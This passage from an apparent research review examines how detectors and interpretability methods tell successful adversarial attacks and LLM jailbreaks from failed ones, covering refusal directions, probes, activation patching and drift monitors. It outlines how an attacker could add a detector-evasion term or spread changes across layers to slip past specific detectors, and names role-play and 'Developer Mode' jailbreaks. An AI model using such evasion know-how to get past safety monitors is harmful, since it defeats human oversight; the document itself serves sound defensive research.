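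These percentages are consistent with about 30 clean and 30 attacked images per row, since 93.33%, for instance, is 28 out of 30. A detector that catches 30 out of 30 attacks could still miss nearly 10% in the long run, so the results are encouraging but imprecise. Small samples could also explain why the detector did better on FGSM without training on FGSM (100%) than with it (96.75%).

The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit nearly ten times the usual one. Ben Hmida and colleagues chose this limit to test whether paths remain separable under strong manipulation. But stronger perturbations are usually easier to detect, so smaller ones would be a harder test.

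It is also unclear how much the graph's structure helps the detector. The learned weights on the graph's lines are the same for every input. Graphs for FGSM, PGD and Square Attack all averaged 2,330 points, and their number of lines differed by less than 0.2%. The detector may therefore rely mostly on the activations stored at the points. Removing one kind of information at a time would settle this, but Ben Hmida and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. Their table lists running times of 16 to 21 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, although another passage of the paper gives 15 to 25 milliseconds. They recommend the method for audits and investigations after an incident.

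### What detectors learn when failed attacks are missing

A detector cannot learn to tell attacks from ordinary errors if every attacked input in its data is misclassified and every clean one is classified correctly. On such data, a detector that recognised only errors would score perfectly. The table shows which inputs each study used.

| Study | Clean inputs | Attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Carrara and colleagues | All, whether classified correctly or not | Successful only, judging by the counts |
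| Katzir and Elovici | All, with a separate result for correctly classified ones | All attacks succeeded |
| Massoli and colleagues | Selected at random | Treatment of failures not stated |
| Wójcik and colleagues | Correctly classified only, with noisy copies | Successful only |
| Biju and colleagues | Correctly classified only | Successful only |
| Sun and colleagues | All | All, with failures labelled as attacked |
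| Ben Hmida and colleagues | Selection by correctness not stated | Treatment of failures not stated |

Carrara and colleagues appear to have discarded failed attacks, though they do not mention doing so. At the smallest budget, FGSM succeeded 94.4% of the time, and their dataset contains exactly 944 FGSM images. Over the four budgets, 311 of 4,000 FGSM attempts are missing from the dataset.

Katzir and Elovici provide the best evidence of what a detector learned. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified 6.3% of clean images, but these made up about 30% to 40% of the false alarms, so the detector was six to ten times as likely to flag a misclassified clean image as a correctly classified one. Misclassified clean images also switched class often in the last ten layers, like attacked images. Excluding the misclassified clean images raised the detector's AUC from 0.92 to 0.95. The detector therefore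 responds largely to the kind of path that leads to an error, whether or not an attack caused it.

A detector that also flags ordinary errors can still be useful, since a defender may want to catch those too. But a high detection score shows only that the paths of successful attacks differ from those of most clean inputs. It doesn't show that they differ from the paths of ordinary mistakes, or that a failed attack leaves any trace.

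Wójcik and colleagues counted correctly classified noisy images as normal, so their detector could not have done well by flagging every altered image. It is still unclear whether the detector responds to something specific to attacks or only to the resulting wrong label.

Sun and colleagues had failed attacks in their data but didn't score them separately. The 20-layer network still labeled 491 of the 10,000 attacked images correctly. The detector flagged 80.28% of all the attacked images, but this figure doesn't show how many of those 491 it flagged. It could have flagged all of them and 79% of the images the network got wrong, or none of them and 84%.

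How to label failed attacks depends on the detector's purpose. If the detector is meant to catch anyone who tries to manipulate a system, failed attacks should count as attacks. If it is meant to prevent wrong answers, it can let them through, and flagging one counts as a false alarm. Leaving failed attacks out of the data avoids the choice, but then nobody knows how the detector will treat them in use.

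Comparing four groups would separate the two explanations: clean and attacked images, each split by whether the network labels them correctly. An error detector would give high scores to both mislabelled groups, while an attack detector would give high scores to both attacked groups. Carrara and colleagues' 311 missing FGSM images would be a good start, because they come from the same network, method and budgets as the successful attacks. Researchers would have to match the groups by margin, however, since failed attacks may have started further from the decision boundary.

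### Attackers who aim at the detector

Detectors have often failed against adaptive attackers, who take the detector into account, as Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2021) note in the journal version of the face-recognition study. They add that newer methods, which compare an input with the training data, have shown a better balance between detection and resistance to attack. Carrara and colleagues tested their detector only against attackers unaware of it, a case they call over-optimistic, and left other attackers to future work. Ben Hmida and colleagues state that they did not test adaptive attacks, and the other studies report no such tests of their detectors.

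An attack on both systems needs only one extra term. The attacker minimises

J_t(x′) + λ · D(x′),

where J_t is the loss for the target class, D is the detector's estimated probability that the image is attacked, and λ sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. In Carrara and colleagues' design, D is a smooth function of the distances, which in turn depend on the pixels, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the whole expression.

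Katzir and Elovici hoped to prevent this by using nearest neighbours, which have no usable gradient. This masks the gradient and so blocks the simplest attack, but an attacker could still use a smooth approximation of the nearest-neighbour step or a search that needs no gradients.

An attacker can also use a detector's design to work out how to avoid it. Sun and colleagues' detector ignores the last layers, so an attack would pass if it kept the image close to the cat centres in every layer the detector checks and switched it to dog only afterwards. Katzir and Elovici's detector penalises this late switch, so an attacker would have to spread the change over earlier layers, where clean images also switch class. Combining the two detectors would make an attack harder, but the joint attack on many layers' probes in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* suggests that one might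 still succeed.

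## What hidden states show when jailbreaks of language models succeed or fail

In some open language models, the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed. Successful and failed attacks also tend to differ in the first few words of the answer. These results partly fill a gap in the detector studies, most of which left out failed attacks. But automatic judges decided which jailbreaks had succeeded, and some of the measurements may reflect the subject of a request more than what the model will do with it.

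### From labels to answers

An attack on an image classifier changes pixel values slightly, so its size has a natural limit and researchers can compare the attacked image with the original at every layer. A jailbreak changes text, and the new prompt may be many times longer than the original request, with tokens that don't match the original's one for one. Researchers therefore usually compare hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The hidden state there has the same length for every prompt, can include information from all the earlier tokens, and is used by the model to choose the first token of the answer.

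Success is also harder to establish for a jailbreak than for an attack on a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong. A jailbreak succeeds if the model's free-text answer complies with the harmful request, so someone has to read the answer and decide. When there are hundreds of answers to check, researchers usually give this job to another language model, called a judge.

### The refusal direction

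To see whether a model's hidden state resembles its state on requests it refuses, researchers compute a refusal direction. At layer l it is the difference between two averages,

r_l = (mean of h_l over harmful requests) − (mean of h_l over harmless requests),

and the projection of a new prompt's hidden state onto it is

z_l = (h_l · r_l) / ‖r_l‖.

Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the harmful average minus the harmless one, (3, 0), so the projection onto it is the first activation. A jailbreak with the hidden state (1.5, 6) has a projection of 1.5, close to the harmless average of 1, but its second activation is far from the average of 1 in both groups. The projection doesn't measure the second activation because it is perpendicular to the refusal direction.

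The name is also more specific than the formula justifies. The formula compares two sets of requests that differ both in subject and in how the model responds. Arditi and colleagues (2024) tied the direction to refusal by changing hidden states along it, but a projection alone can't separate refusal from a harmful subject. This hardly matters for ordinary requests, because the model refuses the harmful ones and answers the rest, but in a successful jailbreak the model complies even though the subject is still harmful.

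*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball et al., 2024) reported that effective jailbreaks noticeably weaken the model's internal representation of a prompt as harmful. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin et al., 2024) proposed that successful attacks all move a harmful prompt's representation toward those of harmless prompts. On this account, a failed attack either doesn't move the representation far enough or moves it in another direction.

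### Predicting the outcome before the answer

Successful and failed jailbreaks are hard to compare partly because they usually involve different attacks or different requests. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, reduced this problem by keeping the attack fixed and changing only the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Their system prompts described personality traits unrelated to safety. On Llama-2-7B, an open chat model from Meta, one existing attack succeeded on 2% of 50 harmful requests without a system prompt, and on 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. The model never complied with the same requests when they were sent without an attack.

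They then examined the hidden states of the larger Llama-2-13B. They ran each of the 50 requests once without a system prompt and once with each of five personalities, for a total of 300 cases. The reported success rates imply 56 successes and 244 failures. They trained a linear probe to predict the outcome from the last prompt token's hidden state and tested it on cases held out from training.

The probe's AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the detector studies) was between 0.971 and 0.976, depending on the layer. This means the probe scored the success higher in about 97 of every 100 pairs of one success and one failure. Its AUROC was 0.908 on Llama-2-7B.

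The probe's weights define an axis that Park, Kim and colleagues call "refusal-related". They fitted it to the outcomes of attacks, so it differs from the refusal direction defined above, which is computed from harmful and harmless requests. They also tested the axis with 15 role descriptions that users had shared online, such as tutor or engineer.

| System prompts in training | System prompts in the test | AUROC | Correlation of average projection with success rate |
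|---|---|---|---|
| Personalities | Personalities | 0.976 | 0.94 |
| Personalities | Roles | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| Roles | Roles | 0.943 | 0.85 |

The correlations in the last column add less information than they seem to. If a probe gave every success a score of 1 and every failure a score of 0, its average score for each system prompt would equal the success rate for that prompt. Any probe that predicts single outcomes well will therefore produce a high correlation between average score and success rate.

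A more serious problem is that all 50 requests appear under every system prompt. The model probably answers some requests more readily than others, and a probe could learn to recognise those requests by their subject. Park, Kim and colleagues balanced their training and test sets by outcome, but don't mention keeping all six versions of a request in the same set. The test with roles doesn't remove the problem, because it changes the system prompts but keeps the same requests.

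The probe may be detecting the words of the prompt more than the model's decision about how to answer it. It did almost as well at layer 4 (0.971) as at layer 16 (0.976), and the hidden state at layer 4 probably reflects the wording more than any such decision.

When the researchers reworded each personality description ten times, the versions of each description had similar projections on Llama-2-7B, so the axis doesn't depend on the exact wording of the system prompt. But this doesn't test whether the probe is detecting the request, which one could check by training the probe on 40 of the requests and testing it on the other ten. A stricter test would use only requests for which the same attack succeeded under one system prompt and failed under another, because the request could not then explain why the outcomes differed.

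### Attribution graphs

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried to trace the route that a jailbreak takes through the network. They described each layer of Llama-2-7B by a set of features, few of them active at once, and estimated the influence of feature i on feature j in a later layer as

w_ij ≈ (∂u_j/∂a_i) · a_i,

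where a_i is the first feature's activation and u_j is the input to the second. The strength A of a path is the product of the influences along it.

They paired each attack with a harmless prompt and measured how much the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph changed:

rerouting = average of |A_attacked − A_harmless| / A_harmless.

If a path has influences of 0.5 and 0.4 under the harmless prompt and 0.5 and 0.1 under attack, its strength, the product of the two, falls from 0.2 to 0.05. This 75% drop counts as rerouting of 0.75.

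The study covered 30 attacks, four of which succeeded. Rerouting had a correlation of 0.461 with success (p = 0.010). Three simpler measures, such as the number of features that appeared only under attack, had no significant correlation. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks send the computation around the model's safety mechanisms instead of switching them off.

The pattern was clearest within one type of attack. Among 11 attempts, the four successes had rerouting of 0.88 to 1.49, and the seven failures had 0.12 to 0.67. If rerouting were unrelated to success, the chance that the four successes would have the four highest values would be 1 in 330. But the researchers formed this group after seeing the results and added one of the four successes from another category, so the real probability of getting this pattern by chance is higher.

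The main correlation also depends on which layers the graph includes. The original graphs used layers 0 to 5. When Wagle and colleagues extended them to layer 15, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer significant. They attribute the drop to the features in the added layers, which reproduce those layers' computations poorly. But the features also account for only 21% of the variance in layer 3 and 44% in layer 5, so poor reconstruction is an equally good reason to doubt the original correlation.

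A second test, with 500 new pairs, produced no usable rerouting values. The harmless prompts were on unrelated subjects, so the two graphs in each pair shared almost no paths and the measure was always zero. Forty-two of the attacks in this test succeeded, which would have been a much better sample than four.

Wagle and colleagues drew graphs across the network's full depth to see where the paths of three prompts diverge: one harmless prompt, one failed attack and one successful attack. The failed attack resembled the harmless prompt in the early layers. The successful attack differed most clearly in layers 10 to 20, where different features became active and different parts of the prompt influenced the first word of the answer.

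Three prompts are too few to establish a general rule. The failed attack also contained the full text of the harmless prompt, while the successful one didn't, which may explain much of the early resemblance. Failed attacks don't always leave the early layers so similar. For another failed attack, a graph of the first eight layers had 29 features under the harmless prompt and 14 under the attack. The failed attack in the full-depth graphs also resembled its harmless prompt much less near the output, where a separate graph of the same two prompts shrank from 90 features to 33.

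In support, Wagle and colleagues cite a separate two-dimensional plot of hidden states, which they say shows the greatest divergence at layer 15. The plot includes 150 prompts in each of several groups. Successful jailbreaks lay between the harmless and harmful requests at layer 5, moved toward the harmful ones at layer 10, and lay among them at layer 15. But the plot covers only those three layers, so layer 15 may stand out only because it is the deepest of the three. The plot also omits failed attacks, so it can't show where they diverge from successful ones.

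The direction of movement is surprising because Ball and Lin had found that the model represents successful jailbreaks as less harmful. Both findings could be right. The two-dimensional map may mostly reflect the prompt's subject, which a jailbreak doesn't change, while the shift toward compliance happens in a direction the map leaves out. In the example with two activations, a prompt at (1.5, 6) is near the harmless average in one direction and far from it in the other, so whether it looks harmless depends on which direction we plot.

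### Drift during the answer

The prompt is only the start of the path across generated tokens. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, followed that path through the answer and built a detector on it. They first recorded hidden states for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions, reduced each to 64 numbers, and described the two groups as two regions. As the model writes, the drift score compares the current hidden state's distance from each region:

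drift = (distance from the harmless region) − (distance from the harmful region).

A state's drift is its distance from the harmless region minus its distance from the harmful one, so a state at distances 3 and 5 has a drift of −2. If it later lies at distances 6 and 2, its drift is 4. The distances account for each region's shape, so a step of a given size counts as longer in a direction where the region is narrow.

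Single tokens give noisy scores. The detector therefore averages the drift over eight layers and the last eight tokens, and then updates a running score p at each token:

p_t = 0.2 · (new average) + 0.8 · p_(t−1).

Suppose the average jumps from 0 to 5 and stays there. The running score then goes 1.0, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0, 3.4. The detector reacts only after the score has been above its threshold for three tokens in a row, so with a threshold of 2 it would react at the fifth token. It then pauses the answer while a language model judges whether the text so far is harmful. By default, this judge is the model under attack, with new instructions.

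At the end of the prompt, the hidden states of jailbreaks often overlapped with those of harmless requests. During the answer, they moved toward the harmful region. This happened almost at once on Vicuna-7B, another open chat model, but took more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 12 kinds of attack, using 100 harmful requests. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

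| Model | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 5% |

The reported 95% defence rate includes attacks that would have failed without any defence. The detector stopped about 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It typically triggered after 18 to 33 tokens, though it took about 86 for one kind of attack.

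It is unclear how much of this is due to the drift score. Without the language-model judge, the detector raised false alarms on 18.4% of harmless requests, compared with 1.0% for the full system. A version that ignored drift and consulted the judge every 40 tokens also had a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. Using drift cut the added delay per answer from 750 milliseconds to 190. But Liu and colleagues don't report how many attacks the two reduced versions stopped, so drift may mainly save time.

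The false alarms also suggest that drift partly measures the subject of the text. On Vicuna-7B, the detector called its judge an average of 0.06 times per ordinary instruction and 0.47 times per safe request on a sensitive subject. A harmless answer about a dangerous subject may approach the harmful region because it shares vocabulary with harmful answers.

A refusal that names the dangerous subject might drift in the same way. The published curves can't show whether it does, because they cover only successful jailbreaks and harmless answers, not failed attacks. *TrajGuard* therefore shows how successful jailbreaks differ from normal use, just as most of the image detectors showed how successful attacks differ from normal inputs.

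### The first five tokens

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, did include failures. They ran three kinds of attack on four open models, with 60 harmful requests for each of the 12 combinations. Of the 720 attempts, 285 succeeded. Their main measurement uses the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, not its hidden states. At each step t,

S_t = (average score of compliance words) − (average score of refusal words),

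where the compliance words include "Sure" and "Certainly" and the refusal words include "Sorry" and "I cannot". Each average covers the ten highest-scoring tokens on its list. This works somewhat like a classifier's margin, except that its sign doesn't decide the outcome.

Within the first five tokens, the averages for successful and failed attacks were more than one standard deviation apart. Failed attacks tended to turn toward refusal early, while successful ones did so late or never.

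| Measurement | AUROC |
|---|---|
| S before the first token | 0.680 |
| Average S over the first five tokens | 0.771 |
| First token at which S falls below zero | 0.784 |
| Check for refusal keywords | 0.748 |

The difference is real, but too small to predict single outcomes reliably, and it barely improves on a check for refusal keywords. Pooling the 12 combinations also inflates the result. A model that complies often may have a higher S on all its answers, so in pooled data S can predict success by distinguishing between models. The five-token AUROC averaged 0.717 when calculated separately for each combination. It ranged from 0.52, close to guessing, for one attack on Qwen2.5-7B to 0.96 for one on Llama-3.1-8B, though the 0.96 is based on only five successes.

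The models also differed in when successful attacks stood out most from failed ones. Park, Park and colleagues tested whether successful attacks differed from the rest by more than chance, both before the first token and on average over the answer. They found a reliable difference in seven of the 12 combinations. It was larger before the answer began in three of those and during the answer in the other four. The same attack could fall into either group depending on the model, so successful jailbreaks don't all follow one kind of path.

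To connect S with hidden states, the researchers computed a refusal direction in the middle layer of each model and projected the hidden state onto it at every step. If S and the projection both measure refusal, they should be negatively correlated. The table shows the average correlation over the first steps.

| Model | Multi-turn attack | GCG | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.70 | −0.78 | −0.79 |
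| Mistral-7B | −0.17 | −0.46 | −0.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.33 | −0.31 | +0.17 |

Ten of the 12 correlations have the expected sign. If each sign were an independent coin toss, ten or more would match only about 2% of the time, but correlations from the same model aren't independent. Only Llama's correlations are strong. For the other models, the word scores and the projection mostly measure different things. Park, Park and colleagues attribute Qwen's results to their fixed word lists, which may not suit how Qwen refuses.

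On Llama, S usually changed one token before the projection did. The researchers attribute this to each new token becoming part of the input for the next step, so that the hidden state responds to what the model has just written. Once the answer has begun, the projection may therefore reflect a refusal already under way rather than predict one.

The word scores also depend on a prompt's format. In one test, the researchers cut an answer off if S had not turned toward refusal within five tokens. This lowered the attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1% and, they report, cut off no answers to plain harmless requests. But it cut off answers to 46% of harmless requests written in the format of an attack. Much of the signal in the opening tokens may therefore come from the format, which successful and failed attacks share.

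### Judge errors and failures that are not refusals

All these results depend on the labels. Park, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge and counted an answer as a success only if it scored 10 out of 10. To check the judge, they had three experts label 100 answers and took the majority view as correct. They ran the same check on a rule that counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals.

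| Judge | Agreement with experts | Failures counted as successes | Successes counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92% | 4.8% | 13.2% |
| Refusal-phrase rule | 62% | 53.2% | 13.2% |

Even an error rate of 4.8% matters when most attacks fail. If GPT-4 made mistakes at the same rates on the 300 cases in the probe experiment, then about 12 of the 56 answers it labeled as successes were really failures, and it missed about seven real successes. A perfect detector of compliance would then reach an AUROC of about 0.88 against these labels, but the probe reached 0.976. Either GPT-4 made fewer mistakes on these answers, which is possible because the error rates come from a small sample, or the probe also learned to predict GPT-4's mistakes. Expert labels for the 300 answers would show which explanation is correct.

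The studies also define success differently, so the same answer could count as a success in one study and a failure in another. *TrajGuard* counts an answer as a success if GPT-4o gives it a score of 5, while *Beyond Attack Success Rate* uses Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text. Park, Park and colleagues report that their main findings held with other judges.

The refusal-phrase rule's error rate of 53.2% means that more than half of the failed answers contained no typical refusal phrase. Similarly, the word scores for about half of the 435 failed attacks in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* stayed on the compliance side on average. A model can evidently fail to help without refusing, for example by giving a vague answer or misunderstanding the request.

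We should not expect the refusal direction to pick out attacks that fail because the model gives an unhelpful answer instead of refusing, since the hidden states may look like those of ordinary helpful answers. Grouping these failures with refusals therefore makes the comparison with successful attacks less clear. Separating them would show whether the refusal direction predicts refusals better than the current figures indicate.

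Some answers also begin like a refusal and then comply. The refusal-phrase rule missed 13.2% of the experts' successes because those harmful answers contained a typical refusal phrase. In 22 of the 285 successes in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, the word scores started on the compliance side but favoured refusal on average, and Llama Guard still judged the answer harmful. In one of the four successes that Wagle and colleagues found, the model begins by describing itself as responsible and ethical. They report that it then gives technical content, but readers can't check this because the printed answers stop after ten tokens.

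Measurements at the end of the prompt or over the first five tokens can be misleading in these cases, because they may capture the opening refusal and miss the change that follows. *TrajGuard* follows more of the answer, but its averaged curves would blur a sudden change that came at a different token in each answer. Researchers could have human readers mark the token at which each answer first becomes harmful, then line up the paths at that token instead of at the start. This would show whether the projection onto the refusal direction falls before the harmful text begins, signalling the change in advance, or only afterwards, following the text.

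## Whether changing a language model's hidden states changes the outcome

A probe can predict whether a jailbreak will succeed even if the feature it detects isn't the cause. To test for a cause, researchers change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes. In several open models, such changes restore the refusal that a jailbreak had removed. In role-play jailbreaks, harmful and harmless requests can still be told apart from the hidden states where the model reads the request, but much less well where the answer begins. Some changes that restore refusal also make the model refuse harmless requests, so a restored refusal is weak evidence of why an attack worked.

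### How activation patching works

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding the refusal direction to models' hidden states makes them refuse harmless requests, and that removing it makes them answer harmful ones. Coalson and Hong repeated the removal on four models in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), and all four answered far more harmful requests.

Adding a vector that is too long can push the hidden state to a place that no real prompt would produce, and the answer turns into nonsense. Activation patching avoids much of this problem by using states from the model's own runs. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy part of the hidden state from one run into the same layer of the other, and let the remaining layers compute the answer. If the answer changes, the copied part was enough to change it.

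The copied part can be a token's whole hidden state or only its component along one direction. For a direction v of length 1, the patched state is

h_patched = h − (h · v)v + (h′ · v)v,

where h is the state in the run that receives the patch and h′ is the state in the run that supplies it. Take the jailbreak from the earlier example, with the hidden state (1.5, 6), and suppose that the same request without the jailbreak gives (4, 1) and a refusal. Copying the whole state gives (4, 1), while copying only the first activation gives (4, 6). If the model refuses in both cases, restoring the first activation is enough. If it refuses only after the full copy, the second activation matters too. The partial copy is more specific, but (4, 6) is a mixture that neither prompt produced.

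A patch that restores refusal doesn't prove that the jailbreak worked by changing the patched part. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe, so a patch can cause refusal where no attack had suppressed it.

### Where in a prompt refusal can start

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-3B, a small open chat model, on "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They then copied hidden states from the bomb run into the cake run, for one token and three neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused to explain how to make a cake.

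| Token that received the patch | Effect |
|---|---|
| Words before "cake" | None |
| "Cake", replaced by the state for "bomb" | Refusal, starting from the early layers |
| The question mark after it | Almost none in early layers, strongest of all in intermediate layers |
| Tokens between the question mark and the end | Weaker |
| Last token of the prompt | Stronger again, but below the peak |

The words before "cake" serve as a check on the method. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the two runs are identical up to the word that differs. The effect at "cake" is expected, since copying the early state for "bomb" amounts to swapping the word. The result at the question mark is more informative because the question mark is the same in both prompts, so its hidden state can differ only after the layers have brought in information from the word before it.

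Hu and colleagues repeated the test on 40 pairs of prompts, aligned at the word that made one of them harmful, and again found that the layers where a patch could cause refusal were deeper for tokens further after that word. They interpret this as the refusal signal moving to deeper layers as the model processes the prompt. But some of the shift could occur with any kind of information, because information about a word reaches later tokens only through the layers. Repeating the test with two harmless words, such as "cake" and "bread", and tracking the layers at which a patch changes the topic of the answer would show whether the shift is specific to refusal.

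As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, these patches show where a copied state is sufficient for refusal, but not which parts of the network are necessary for it. The pairs also contain no jailbreaks. The results still narrow down how GCG can work, since it appends an optimised string of tokens to the request. Later tokens can't alter the hidden states of earlier ones, so the attack leaves the request's hidden states unchanged and has to act through those of the tokens after the request.

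To test whether this trace can still be detected, they trained a detector on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts and applied it to attacks. They set its threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of safe requests that sound dangerous. The detector caught 96.5% of GCG attack prompts on Mistral-7B and 85.4% on Llama-3.1-8B.

The Llama figure is weak evidence that the detector catches successful attacks. Only 11.7% of the GCG prompts succeeded on that model without a defence, so if both figures cover the same prompts, the 14.6% that the detector missed could include every success. On Mistral, 55.4% succeeded and the detector missed 3.5%, so on the same assumption it caught at least 94% of the successes. The trace of a harmful request therefore survives many successful attacks on that model.

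### The link that role-play weakens

A role-play jailbreak puts text before the request as well as after it, so it could also change how the model represents the request. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested this on four open models with 920 harmful requests from two public collections. They embedded each request in four role-play settings, such as a military intelligence briefing. Without role-play, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the requests, depending on the model and the collection. With role-play, they refused 0% to 10.4%.

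For each harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form. This reduces the problem that a difference between harmful and harmless prompts may reflect only their subject. They averaged the hidden states of each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. If r is this difference without role-play and d is the difference with it, the share that remains is

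score = (d · r) / ‖r‖².

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means nothing remains along it. For example, if r is (3, 0) and d is (0.3, 0.4), the score is 0.9/9, or 0.1.

Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the score at the tokens of the request and at the fixed tokens that introduce the model's answer. In three of the models, they could also compare requests the model stopped refusing with those it still refused. Where role-play removed the refusal, the late layers scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. Where the model still refused, they scored 0.26 to 0.30 at the start of the answer.

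So the link between recognising harm and refusing weakens. The hidden states at the request still separate harmful from harmless requests, but little of that difference is present when the model begins to answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call this "safety-relay attenuation". They caution that they measured a pattern at two positions and have not identified the mechanism that connects them.

Failed attacks weakened the link too. When the model still refused, about 70% of the original difference was gone at the start of the answer, so successful and failed attacks differ in degree. The scores are group averages and don't measure how well the remaining difference predicts the outcome for a single request. The cases where the model stopped refusing include unhelpful answers as well as harmful ones, so not all of them are successful jailbreaks.

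For three of the four models, the prompts without role-play also contained a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, and this difference may have contributed to the change. Gemma-2-9B received no system message in either condition and still showed the pattern, with scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer.

### Undoing the effect of role-play

To test whether the weakened signal matters, Chowdhury and colleagues restored it by adding a multiple of r − d to the hidden states at the start of the answer. At the best layers and strengths, the model again refused every request that role-play had stopped it from refusing. When they removed the signal from plain harmful requests, the model stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them.

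These figures are exploratory, because the researchers used the same requests to calculate the change and to measure its effect. They tested later changes on separate requests. In those tests, they divided the role-play text into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and recorded hidden states with and without each part. For each part, they then shifted the states at the start of the answer toward the average recorded without it, leaving the prompt unchanged. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of harmful answers for prompts without a persona.

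| Model | Shift that undoes the scenario | Shift that undoes the closing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | −29.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | −33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | −10.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | −35.0 |

The shifts reduced harmful answers in all four models, but they were not selective. Undoing the scenario raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. In Gemma, the shift mostly made the model refuse requests in general, so it provides little evidence about what the scenario had changed.

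In a more detailed test on Llama, replacing the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with their outputs from the prompt without the scenario reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points. Copying the heads' outputs in the other direction raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points. This asymmetry would make sense if the attack depends on several changes at once, because undoing one would be enough to stop it, while making only that one would often not be enough to cause it.

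### The fewest changes that restore refusal

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of each successful jailbreak separately. Their method, LOCA, compares the jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused, and searches for a small set of patches that makes the model refuse again. Each patch changes one feature of one token's hidden state. The features come from sparse autoencoders, and people can often interpret them.

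Because the two prompts differ in length, LOCA first stretches or shortens the list of tokens in the plain request until it matches the jailbreak. It then measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer are from those after the plain request. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For every token i and feature direction v, LOCA estimates how much a patch would change this gap:

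estimated change = (g_i · v) · ((h′_i − h_i) · v),

where g_i is the gradient of the gap with respect to the token's hidden state h_i in the jailbreak, and h′_i is the matching state from the plain request. If the gradient along some feature is −0.5 and the plain request has 1.5 more of that feature, the patch should reduce the gap by about 0.75. LOCA makes the patch with the largest expected reduction, recalculates all the estimates and repeats.

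| Model | Layer | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Early layers | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | From layer 36 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 10 | 12 |

Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted for the comparison, usually failed to restore refusal even with 20 patches. Both methods average their estimates over all tokens and choose every patch at the start. LOCA also did worse on Gemma-2-2B when Kumar and Ahuja gave it the same limitations.

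The patch counts favour LOCA because they depend on matching the first token of the refusal, which LOCA is built to do. LOCA also did better than the other methods when the researchers judged full answers to 50 jailbreaks on Llama. However, they judged those answers only after all 20 patches, so we don't know whether six patches usually prevent a harmful answer or only change how it begins.

LOCA is also meant to find a minimal set of patches, but it doesn't guarantee one. It chooses patches one at a time, so it can miss a pair that works only in combination.

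One jailbreak of Llama combined an instruction to act in a "Developer Mode" with a question about how to buy firearms illegally. Two patches at layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak hid that the request was harmful and made it resemble a harmless programming task.

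At layer 3, the same jailbreak took five patches, and the explanation was much less clear. The last patch strengthened a feature that responds to harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. The researchers suspect they misunderstood the feature. An explanation that makes sense at one layer and not at another may depend on which features are available at each layer.

LOCA fails when the jailbreak's answer starts with the same token as the refusal, because the gap at the first token is then already small and LOCA has almost nothing to correct. In one example, the model begins by declining and then gives a second answer in "Developer Mode". In another, the jailbreak asks for numbered writing tasks, so the answer opens with the Roman numeral "I", which is also the first word of the refusal. The opening words matched in 10.0% of the eligible jailbreaks on Llama and 5.5% on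 Gemma-2-2B. Comparing the first several tokens, as Kumar and Ahuja suggest for future work, would help with the writing tasks but might still miss a long opening refusal.

### How narrow the successful region can be

If a few small patches are enough to stop a jailbreak, the hidden states that lead to success may fill only a narrow region. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The attack was an image optimised to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Lin mixed the attack image's activations at one layer with those of a natural image,

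h_mix = (1 − μ) · h_attack + μ · h_natural,

and increased μ until the attack failed.

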